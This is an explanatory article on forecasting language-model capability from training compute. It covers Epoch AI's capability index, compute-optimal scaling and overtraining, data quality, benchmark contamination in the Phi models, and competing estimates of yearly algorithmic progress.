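A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

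The published fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Shifting or stretching the scale would fit the data equally well, so Ho and colleagues fixed it by giving WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning about pronouns, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For the public index, the ECI, Epoch AI rescales the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to be included, and its ECI can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds new data.

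Because the calculation makes no use of compute or release dates, the index can provide a fair test of whether compute predicts capability, as long as nobody imputed the compute figures from benchmark scores. Ho's team found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

A = k ln C + b

The constant b is higher for better training methods. The team estimated k from three generations of Meta's models, which gave 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168. Ten times the compute then adds 0.168 × ln 10 = 0.39 units. That is a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or roughly 10 points on the public ECI. Across the three estimates of k, the gain ranges from 0.28 to 0.46 units. The largest runs grow about fivefold a year, which adds 0.27 units a year. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so about half of the improvement came from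 something other than larger runs.

A forecast in ECI units is a forecast of average test performance, so it may be well off for a particular skill. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch AI also warns that developers can train specifically for popular benchmarks, which would make their models look more capable than they are.

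### Compute and scores in 809 models

The largest attempt to separate compute from other causes is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected MMLU-Pro scores and training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + period + developer + residual

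Here y is the MMLU-Pro score, adjusted so that random guessing gives 0. The period term captures improvements in methods across the whole field, and the developer term captures whatever makes one company consistently more efficient than another. The residual is the part of a model's score that compute, release period and developer don't explain.

The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.79 = 2.2. For a model at 50%, the odds rise from 1:1 to 2.2:1, or 69%. For a model at 80%, they rise from 4:1 to 8.8:1, or 90%. The standard error of β is 0.19, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 1.17. Across that interval, the model at 50% could rise to between 60% and 76% on average.

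Compute explains 32% of the variation in log-odds across all the models, the developer terms explain 14%, and 47% is unexplained. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute explains 45%. These percentages depend on the sample as well as on how much compute matters. In this sample, a model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times more compute than one at the 5th, and such a wide spread raises the share of variation that compute can explain. But many of the models are fine-tuned from the same base models, with only 211 base models behind 770 of the entries. Versions of one base model have the same or nearly the same compute figure, so compute can explain little of the difference between them.

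Dividing the other terms by β converts them into compute. By the end of the period, improvements shared across the field had the same effect as using 7.5 times more compute. Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient as a typical small developer, and DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient. Even after adjusting for developer and release period, a major developer's model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times more compute than one at the 90th percentile to reach the same capability.

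A 41-fold spread corresponds to 1.27 in log-odds, or about 0.64 on either side of the middle if the spread is symmetrical. If the fitted curve gives an expected score of 69%, about eight models in ten should score between 54% and 81%. A score of 60% is well within that range and needs no special explanation.

### Testing the result for frontier models

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute, and conclude that no company or country is likely to keep its lead without superior access to it. The top score rose from 30.2% in the first period (Llama 2 70B) to 84.6% in the last (GPT-4.5), a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. They estimate that scaling contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer 0.3, while the model-specific residual was 1.3 lower for GPT-4.5 than for Llama 2.

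Scaling accounts for more than the entire gain only because the study assigns so much compute to GPT-4.5. It lists Llama 2 70B at 10^23.9 FLOP and GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 (4e27), a 5,000-fold increase. The GPT-4.5 figure comes from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates for models whose details are undisclosed. It is more than 60 times Epoch AI's figure of 6.4e25, eight times the compute of Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knows of, and three times Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026. A run that size was very unlikely for a model released in early 2025.

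The table shows scaling's contribution recalculated with lower figures, keeping β at 0.79. The last column gives scaling's share of GPT-4.5's total score. That share depends on the amount of compute used as the starting point, and starting from 1e18 FLOP reproduces the study's published shares of 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5.

| GPT-4.5's compute (FLOP) | Basis | Log-odds from scaling | Share of the gain since Llama 2 | Share of GPT-4.5's score |
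|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4e25 | Epoch AI, from benchmark scores | 1.5 | 59% | 72% |
| 2e26 | Ten times GPT-4 | 1.9 | 75% | 76% |
| 6e26 | Nesov, from hardware | 2.3 | 89% | 80% |
| 4e27 | Mertens and colleagues | 2.9 | 115% | 88% |

Scaling is still the largest contributor in every row. But with any of the three lower compute figures, scaling's share of GPT-4.5's score is close to the 77% for Llama 2 70B, so the comparison no longer supports the claim that the frontier has become more dependent on compute. None of the lower figures is reliable enough to settle whether it has, because Epoch AI imputed its figure from benchmark scores and the others are uncertain by a large factor.

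Because the LifeArchitect.ai estimates were weak, the paper repeats the analysis without them. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the top model, with a score of 73.2%, and scaling again appears to contribute the most. But this check lists DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches 6ND with the model's total parameters instead of its active ones. With the correct figure, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, scaling accounts for about 0.5 of the 1.8 gain in log-odds since Llama 2 70B, or just over a quarter. The rest came from better methods and from whatever DeepSeek did well with this model.

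The study also does not cover how developers have built their best models since 2025. Its data end in March 2025, and it leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because it has no measure of the compute they use while answering. The study reports that when these models are included, frontier progress depends less on scale, though scale still contributes the most. Its compute estimates count fine-tuning tokens where developers disclose them, but the 6ND formula leaves out reinforcement learning. That omission is small for most models in the sample but large for many released since.

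The slope of 0.79 depends less on GPT-4.5, because only 16 of the 809 models rely on LifeArchitect.ai, but it may still be too steep for forecasting the frontier. Among the 61 major-developer models with the most compute, the slope is only 0.47. With that slope, ten times the compute raises a model's score from 80% to 86%, compared with 90% at a slope of 0.79. Overestimating the compute of the best models would flatten the slope, so the true value for large models could lie between the two. Forecasters should calculate a frontier model's expected score with both slopes.

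## Same compute, different capability: data and model size

Two models trained with the same compute can differ widely in capability, depending on how the developer uses it. Under the formula C ≈ 6ND, a fixed amount of compute (C) allows either more parameters (N) or more tokens (D). With 5.76e23 FLOP, a developer could train a model with 280 billion parameters on about 340 billion tokens, or one with 70 billion parameters on about 1.4 trillion. The developer also chooses which text to train on, and the formula doesn't include that choice.

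### The compute-optimal split

Kaplan's group advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on model size. For ten times the compute, it recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers then trained many large models of very different sizes on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded that these models were far too large for their budgets. They traced part of the earlier error to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's group used a schedule of the same length for every model and estimated the loss of shorter runs by measuring it partway through, when the learning rate was still high. A short run with a schedule matched to its length would have reached a lower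 loss.

Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. In one analysis, the team took nine compute budgets and trained models of several sizes with each. The loss was lowest at an intermediate size every time. In another, the team fitted a formula to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more tokens. To find the best split, replace D with C/(6N) and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives:

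αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for N gives a model size proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, the exponent is about one half, so parameters and tokens both grow with the square root of compute and their ratio stays constant, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so the best model for 5.76e23 FLOP has √(5.76e23/120) ≈ 69 billion parameters and is trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

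The coefficients that Hoffmann's team published for its formula actually imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts its other two analyses. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a chart and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

This version gives about 20. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed the cause. The fitting program had averaged the errors over the models instead of adding them, so it stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper made the fit even worse.

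The ratio also holds up when the parameter counts are uncertain. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter under each reading. But *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) found that the best ratio changes with the tokeniser, while the best number of bytes of text per parameter stays nearly constant. Besiroglu's team also mentions work by DeepSeek in which better data lowered the best ratio.

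### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had already trained a 280-billion-parameter model called Gopher. To test the new rule, Hoffmann's team used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as many tokens.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
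| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Compute by 6ND (FLOP) | 5.0e23 | 5.9e23 |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 79.2% | 80.8% |

A forecaster who knew Gopher's score and both compute figures would have predicted about 60% on MMLU for Chinchilla. Using Mertens and colleagues' slope of 0.79, the 17% difference in compute (6ND) adds only about one point. At that slope, Chinchilla's actual gain of 7.6 points would have required roughly three times Gopher's compute. Forecasters using other methods also underestimated progress. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla beat the June 2023 prediction in March 2022.

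Besides allocating compute differently from Gopher, Chinchilla used a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different tokeniser and a different mix of the same data sources. The corrected loss formula gives a rough estimate of how much allocation contributed. It predicts that a compute-optimal run could have matched Gopher's loss with 2.5e23 FLOP, so Gopher's split wasted about half its compute. This twofold difference is smaller than the threefold one implied by MMLU, but the MMLU estimate uses a slope from a harder test and later models, so the two figures agree about as well as could be expected.

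Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two comparable runs at large scale. They also warned that Chinchilla might have seen more of the test material because it trained on more text. They therefore gave less weight to Chinchilla's lower loss on standard text collections than to its results on MMLU and similar tests, where they thought leakage was less of a concern.

### Why developers overtrain small models

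The 20-to-1 rule minimises loss for a given training budget, but a developer also pays to run the model. Each token in use costs about 2N FLOP, so the total over the model's lifetime is:

6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (tokens processed in use)

A smaller N lowers both terms. The developer can make up for the lost capability by training for longer, which is known as overtraining. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) considers a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to process 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to the same quality takes more training compute but reduces the lifetime total by 17%.

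Repeated sampling, in which a model tries the same problem several times, favors even smaller models trained on more data. With the compute a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one attempt, a 7-billion-parameter model can make ten. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) included these attempts in the compute budget and found that the best models were much smaller and far more overtrained than the 20-to-1 rule suggests. Its experiments used models with fewer than 1 billion parameters and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which is useful only if the user can identify the correct attempt.

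Overtraining is now normal. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) collected parameter and token counts for 257 base models. The median was 1,040 tokens per parameter for conventional models with 1 to 10 billion parameters and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. For mixture-of-experts models, it was 1,640 per active parameter.

The corrected formula can estimate how much this reduces capability per training FLOP. Every row below uses 7.2e23 FLOP, the training compute of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shown in the last row. The final column gives the compute needed to reach the same loss with the best split between model size and data.

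| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss | Compute needed with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 billion | 1.5 trillion | 20 | 1.968 | 7.2e23 |
| 24 billion | 4.9 trillion | 200 | 1.982 | 4.4e23 |
| 11 billion | 11 trillion | 1,000 | 2.008 | 1.9e23 |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 2.022 | 1.3e23 |

A model trained on 200 tokens per parameter uses 1.6 times the compute that a compute-optimal model would need to reach the same loss, a difference smaller than the error in most compute estimates. For Llama 3 8B the factor is about 5.5. The true factor is probably higher, because the formula was fitted mostly to runs with fewer than 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that the loss kept falling, but that formulas fitted only to ordinary ratios overestimated the benefit of the extra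 tokens.

Overtraining can also distort the slope that forecasters use. Meta trained its 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens each. The larger one used 53 times more compute, but its ratio of 39 tokens per parameter is also much closer to the best ratio. By the formula, producing the same difference between two models trained at the best ratio would take about 270 times more compute. So a slope fitted to such a family is too steep for a developer who increases parameters and tokens together. The rule of about 10 ECI points for ten times the compute is based on Meta's families, so it may be somewhat high.

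### Same compute, better text

Data quality is harder to put into a formula, but developers can test it by training the same model on the same number of tokens and changing only the text. Researchers at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, did this with FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text, and a subset called FineWeb-Edu. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes how they made the subset. They had a Llama 3 model rate pages for educational value, trained a small classifier on the ratings and kept only pages the classifier scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the original. With equal compute, training on the subset raised the MMLU score from about 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from about 46% to 57%.

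A filter that selects educational pages should help most on school-style tests, so these gains probably overstate the improvement in general capability. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) cautions that most of its experiments were small and that larger ones might give more reliable guidance.

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of experiment into a competition in which entrants choose or filter the text, while the organisers fix the model and the training recipe. The organisers' best dataset took a 7-billion-parameter model to 64% on MMLU with 2.6 trillion tokens, or 1.1e23 FLOP. Llama 3 8B scores 66% with 6.6 times as much compute, but much of that difference comes from overtraining. If both models had used the same text, the formula suggests that Llama 3 8B's extra training would have been equivalent to only about a 2.5-fold increase in well-allocated compute.

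Strict filtering leaves less text, so a developer may have to train on it more than once. In a comparison at equal compute by Huang and colleagues, a 778-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.088 after one pass over fresh text and 2.095 after four passes over a quarter as much. Four passes did little harm at that scale, although each further repeat helps less than the one before.

### Phi and the charge of training for the test

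Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known attempt to replace compute with better data. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on filtered code and on textbook-style lessons and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved about 51% of the HumanEval programming problems, slightly more than GPT-3.5. By 6ND, the run took around 4e20 FLOP, several hundred times less than GPT-3, though that figure excludes the compute used to train GPT-3.5. Phi presumably also explains much of Microsoft's very high efficiency in Mertens and colleagues' estimates.

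Critics objected that the exercises closely resembled HumanEval problems. Gunasekar's team had anticipated this and removed more than 40% of the exercises for being too similar to the test. The model retrained on the rest still beat StarCoder, a much larger coding model. This rules out simple copying as the main explanation, but a model can also be fitted to a test's style and range of topics.

Fresh questions are a better check. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new problems designed to match GSM8K, a popular school arithmetic benchmark. Phi models were among those that consistently did worse on the new set, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both. One Phi-3 model lost nearly 10 percentage points but still solved over two-thirds of the new problems, about as many as far larger models did. Fitting to the benchmark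 therefore inflated Phi's scores, but most of its advantage on this test was real.

### Falcon 180B and Llama 3 8B

Outside controlled experiments, these causes are mixed together. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B in September 2023, after training it on 3.5 trillion tokens with about 3.8e24 FLOP. Meta released Llama 3 8B seven months later, after training it with about 7e23 FLOP. Falcon scores about 70% on MMLU and Llama 3 8B about 66%, although five times the compute should have put Falcon well ahead.

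The way each model split its compute between parameters and data makes the result more surprising. Falcon had 19 tokens per parameter, almost exactly the recommended ratio, while Llama 3 8B had far more. Correcting for this difference with the loss formula raises Falcon's compute advantage from 5-fold to 29-fold. Its four-point lead on MMLU accounts for perhaps a factor of two, so a factor of roughly 15 needs another explanation.

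Some of that difference comes from shared progress over time. The two models are closer together in time than the earliest and latest periods in Mertens and colleagues' study, so shared progress should explain less than the 7.5-fold gain found there. That leaves at least a factor of two for Meta's own data and methods. The division is rough because improvements in data, such as better filtering, count as shared progress if everyone adopts them. Separating the two properly would require a Falcon-sized training run on Meta's text, which Meta hasn't released. The *DataComp-LM* result suggests that data matters a great deal here, because its model came within about six points of Falcon using public web text and a thirty-fifth of the compute.

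### What to check before trusting the FLOP figure

The quickest check is to divide training tokens by parameters, using active parameters for a mixture-of-experts model, and compare the result with the ratios of the models used to fit the forecaster's curve. If those models were also trained on about 1,000 tokens per parameter, the curve already includes the usual inefficiency of overtraining, and correcting for it again would count it twice. A model with 20 tokens per parameter should then perform as well as the curve predicts for nearly four times its compute. A model with only one or two, like Gopher, effectively loses about half its compute. Most leading developers no longer publish either number, so this check works mainly for models with open weights.

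The source of a model's training data usually indicates only whether to raise or lower the expected score. Heavy filtering or text written by a stronger model should raise it, particularly on tests that resemble the chosen text, while lightly filtered web text should lower it. Either adjustment can only be rough, because efficiency varies widely even among one developer's models.

The spread also depends on the benchmark. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on MATH Level 5, it widened from 41-fold to 186-fold, which they took as a sign that some developers had targeted mathematics. A forecaster can check for this by comparing a model's score on a well-known test with its score on questions its developer could not have trained on, because they are private or were written after the training data was collected. If a small model beats its compute-based expectation on the public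 test but not on the unseen questions, the compute figure was probably a fair guide to its capability.

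## Adjusting for better algorithms over time

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute, so a curve fitted to last year's models underestimates this year's. Forecasters usually correct for this with a yearly multiplier on compute, but published estimates of that multiplier range from about 3 to 60. Some of the gain may appear only in large training runs, in which case no single multiplier would suit every model.

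### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compare pairs of training methods, where a method includes everything about training except the amount of compute. Suppose a model trained by the old method with compute C performs as well as one trained by the new method with a smaller amount, C′. The compute-equivalent gain of the new method is:

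f(C) = C / C′

A gain of 4 means the new method needs a quarter of the compute. The gain depends on C because a method may help large runs more than small ones.

Most forecasters ignore that possibility and assume that the gain grows by the same factor, g, every year at every scale. A model trained t years after a reference date then has an effective compute of:

C_eff = C × g^t

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and took about 2e25 FLOP to train. If g is 3, a developer could have matched it two years later with 2e25 / 9 = 2.2e24 FLOP. If g is 6, the developer would have needed 2e25 / 36 = 5.6e23 FLOP. These estimates differ by a factor of 4, which is already more than the error in a well-documented compute figure. After five years, they would differ by a factor of 32.

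The choice of g matters just as much for the largest runs, whose training compute grows about fivefold a year. Their effective compute grows 15-fold a year if g is 3 and 30-fold if g is 6. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the growth from hardware, investment and algorithms in this way and gives a deliberately cautious estimate of tenfold a year.

### How researchers estimate the yearly gain

The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard test texts and fitted a version of Hoffmann's loss formula in which parameters and data become more productive over time:

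L = A / (N e^(pt))^α + B / (D e^(qt))^β

N e^(pt) is the effective number of parameters and D e^(qt) is the effective number of tokens, so effective compute grows at the rate p + q. In the fit, it doubles every 8.4 months, or grows by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. The 95% interval runs from a factor of about 1.8 to 6.3 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a much wider interval of 1.5 to 64, based on updated data. The estimate covers only pretraining and can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

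The figure of 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where Ho and colleagues used benchmark scores instead of loss. They model capability as A = k ln C + b, where C is training compute. If better methods raise b by Δb, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. Among the most capable models of their time, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

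This estimate depends heavily on which of Meta's model families is used to calculate k. The first Llama family gives a yearly gain of 5, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, with confidence intervals that stretch from 1 to 50. A lower k raises the estimate because it attributes more of the improvement to better methods and makes each unit of that improvement equivalent to more compute. Overtraining in the small Llama models probably inflates k, so the central estimate of 6 may be too low.

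The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The paper takes a simpler approach. It uses several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. For each score, it finds the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had needed, then fits a line to their compute over time. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and an average using the analyst's own weights for each score falls 57-fold.

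| Method | Models from | Yearly gain | Compute to match GPT-4 after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 2012–2023 | 3 | 2.2e24 |
| Combined benchmark scores | 2023–2025, mostly | 6 | 5.6e23 |
| Cheapest model at each score, median | 2023–2025 | 16 | 7.8e22 |
| Cheapest model at each score, weighted average | 2023–2025 | 57 | 6.2e21 |

MIRI's own data show that the last two rows are too low for GPT-4 itself. At a score of 20, just below GPT-4's, the compute requirement fell by a factor of 8.6 a year, which gives 2.7e23 FLOP after two years. For other scores, the yearly factor ranged from 2.1 to 30,000. The rate also depends on the chosen performance level in image classification. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88% accuracy, equivalent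 to falling by factors of about 3 and 250,000 a year.

A few unusual models can produce such extremes. In a discussion of the post, one critic argued that the result depended heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3, which were both trained with a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When MIRI's analyst repeated the calculation without them, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The analyst and the critic then forecast how far the compute needed to match a recent DeepSeek model would fall in the year to September 2026. They disagreed much less about this than about the method, with the analyst's central guess at 20-fold and the critic's at about 13-fold.

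### Catching up and advancing the frontier

MIRI's figures measure catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Anyone with release dates, scores and compute figures can observe it directly. Progress at the frontier is how much algorithmic advances improve the most capable models, for a given growth in compute. Measuring it requires knowing what an older method would have achieved with today's compute budgets, and hardly anyone uses that much compute on an outdated method.

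Catch-up should usually be faster than progress at the frontier. A developer who is catching up knows that the target is reachable and can often copy the method or train on text that a stronger model wrote. Training on such text can't take the leading developer past the best existing model in the same way. Catch-up estimates also use the model that reached each score with the least compute, so an unusually efficient model or an underestimated compute figure makes progress look faster.

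Differences between companies can look like progress too. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's methods may have been better than xAI's all along. Nothing suggests the field improved fivefold in a month, a rate that would compound to more than 200 million-fold (5^12) in a year.

Even so, catch-up has been fast in cleaner comparisons. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outscored it with a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. The newer model writes much longer answers, which raises its score and its running cost, but the two base models also scored about the same. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed for a 15% adjusted score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold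 in about two years, or roughly 7-fold a year. Progress shared across the field accounted for only part of that 50-fold drop (an estimated 7.5-fold), and the developers' own methods contributed about as much.

A catch-up rate is right for estimating when a smaller company could reproduce last year's best model, but it would overstate how good the next large run will be. The *Rosetta Stone* estimate of 6 is more suitable for predicting the next large run, since it follows the models that set capability records.

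### Gains that grow with scale

A yearly rate doesn't show which inventions produced the gain. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but warned that no gain in their data reached even 10,000-fold. Gundlach's team tried to reproduce the total from individual inventions.

The team began with ablations, replacing one modern component at a time in a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer (the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models) and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest single gain, 1.9-fold, came from a better way of keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range. A modern optimiser gave a 1.7-fold gain, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.4-fold. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

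Multiplying all the gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, the standard type of language network before the Transformer, predicts a total gain of 21.7-fold. When the team compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM directly, the gain was only 7.9-fold. The ablations may overstate the gains from newer parts because an outdated part may do more harm in a modern model than in the older models it came from. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenisers raises the total to about 76-fold, but 22,000 is still about 290 times larger.

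The team then trained both types of network at a range of sizes. The part of the loss above a floor of 1.9 fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for Transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is the training compute. At equal loss, the Transformer's gain in compute efficiency over the LSTM grows roughly as C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's compute, so using ten times more compute more than doubles the gain. It was 7.9-fold at a loss that small models could reach and 29-fold at a lower loss. Reversing four of the changes made to the Transformer since 2017 barely altered its exponent, so those changes seem to help small and large runs about equally.

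Extending the curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, the team's figure for a typical notable model of 2023, gives this breakdown:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 |
| From Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | 3.7 |
| Everything else in the calculation | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two gains grow with scale, and they make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The real shortfall is probably larger, because Gundlach and colleagues count from 2012 and the 22,000-fold gain starts in 2014. At the older study's rate, the gain counted from 2012 would be more than 50,000-fold, about 16 times what they could reproduce.

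The total is sensitive to errors in the exponents because the LSTM experiments used less than 1e17 FLOP, and the calculation extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still match the experiments at 1e16 FLOP. The LSTMs might also have scaled better with more tuning. The experiments are better evidence that the gain grows with scale, because it grew within the range the team measured.

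If most of the gain does depend on scale, the yearly rate depends on the model chosen for comparison. For a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use more compute each year but never change in design, the gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2-fold when measured against ordinary Transformers. The growth measured against LSTMs comes entirely from larger runs.

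A single multiplier would then fail for small models and for periods when compute stops growing. The last row of factors in the table, 2.6-fold over 11 years, is only about 9% a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same rate for progress that doesn't depend on scale. That rate leaves out data and tokenisers, and including the team's estimates for both would raise it to about 26% a year, still far below threefold a year.

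*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme case with the formula capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T, after which further gains require more compute. The paper considers the evidence conclusive that past algorithmic progress favoured large training runs. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from such small experiments, and the bias might not last. Researchers looked for methods that suited large runs while compute budgets were growing quickly, and they might look for different ones if budgets stopped growing.

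### Why the data separate compute and algorithms poorly

Compute and algorithms improved over the same years, so researchers fitting a statistical model can attribute much of the same progress to either one. The two also affect each other. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team for Epoch AI, found that the largest past advances had taken a lot of compute to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good in small experiments but fail in large ones. A company with more compute can test more ideas at the scale where it will use them, so some of the progress that researchers attribute to the passage of time came from having more compute.

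Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, adds that developers choose the size of a run after seeing how well their methods work. The 2024 study's formula assumes that all developers in a given year are equally efficient. If developers with better methods use more data, the formula attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates progress. It overestimates progress if better methods let developers use less data. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was 45% a year, the estimates were 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

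Whitfill also compares the 2024 study's exponent for data, about 0.04, with the 0.37 found in controlled experiments. The gap at first suggests that the study overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, and that the true rate was about 12% a year rather than 2.7 times a year. But the controlled experiments subtracted a floor from the loss and the 2024 study mostly didn't, which by itself makes the study's exponent smaller. Ho and colleagues report that including the floor hardly changed their doubling time. The ninefold figure is therefore a weak basis for a correction, although the bias could still be large in either direction.

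Controlled experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. Ablations are experiments of this kind, but so far they have used only tiny models. The *Rosetta Stone* paper partly avoids the problem by estimating k within single model families.

### Choosing an adjustment

The best evidence for a steady yearly gain comes from comparing models of different ages trained with similar compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI estimates that this implies a 2- to 5-fold gain per year. Reasoning training may explain part of that, but growth of 9% a year would have produced only about a 1.5-fold gain over those five years. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard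 to explain if the gains depend on scale.

Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency is currently improving 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, counting both the compute used in post-training and improvements to it. At 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier and has a broadly similar design. Epoch AI thinks that better data and gains that grow with scale both contributed, but isn't sure that they fully explain so large an increase.

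Data is probably the main reason the two sets of findings differ so much. Gundlach's team held data fixed in its experiments and left it out of its total, while newer models of the same size have benefited from years of better filtering and synthetic text. A new network design may help mainly large runs, but better text also helps small ones. For a frontier model, the distinction matters little as long as training compute keeps growing at its past rate, because both kinds of gain continue. If that growth slows, a forecaster who keeps multiplying by 3 or 6 could soon overestimate progress.

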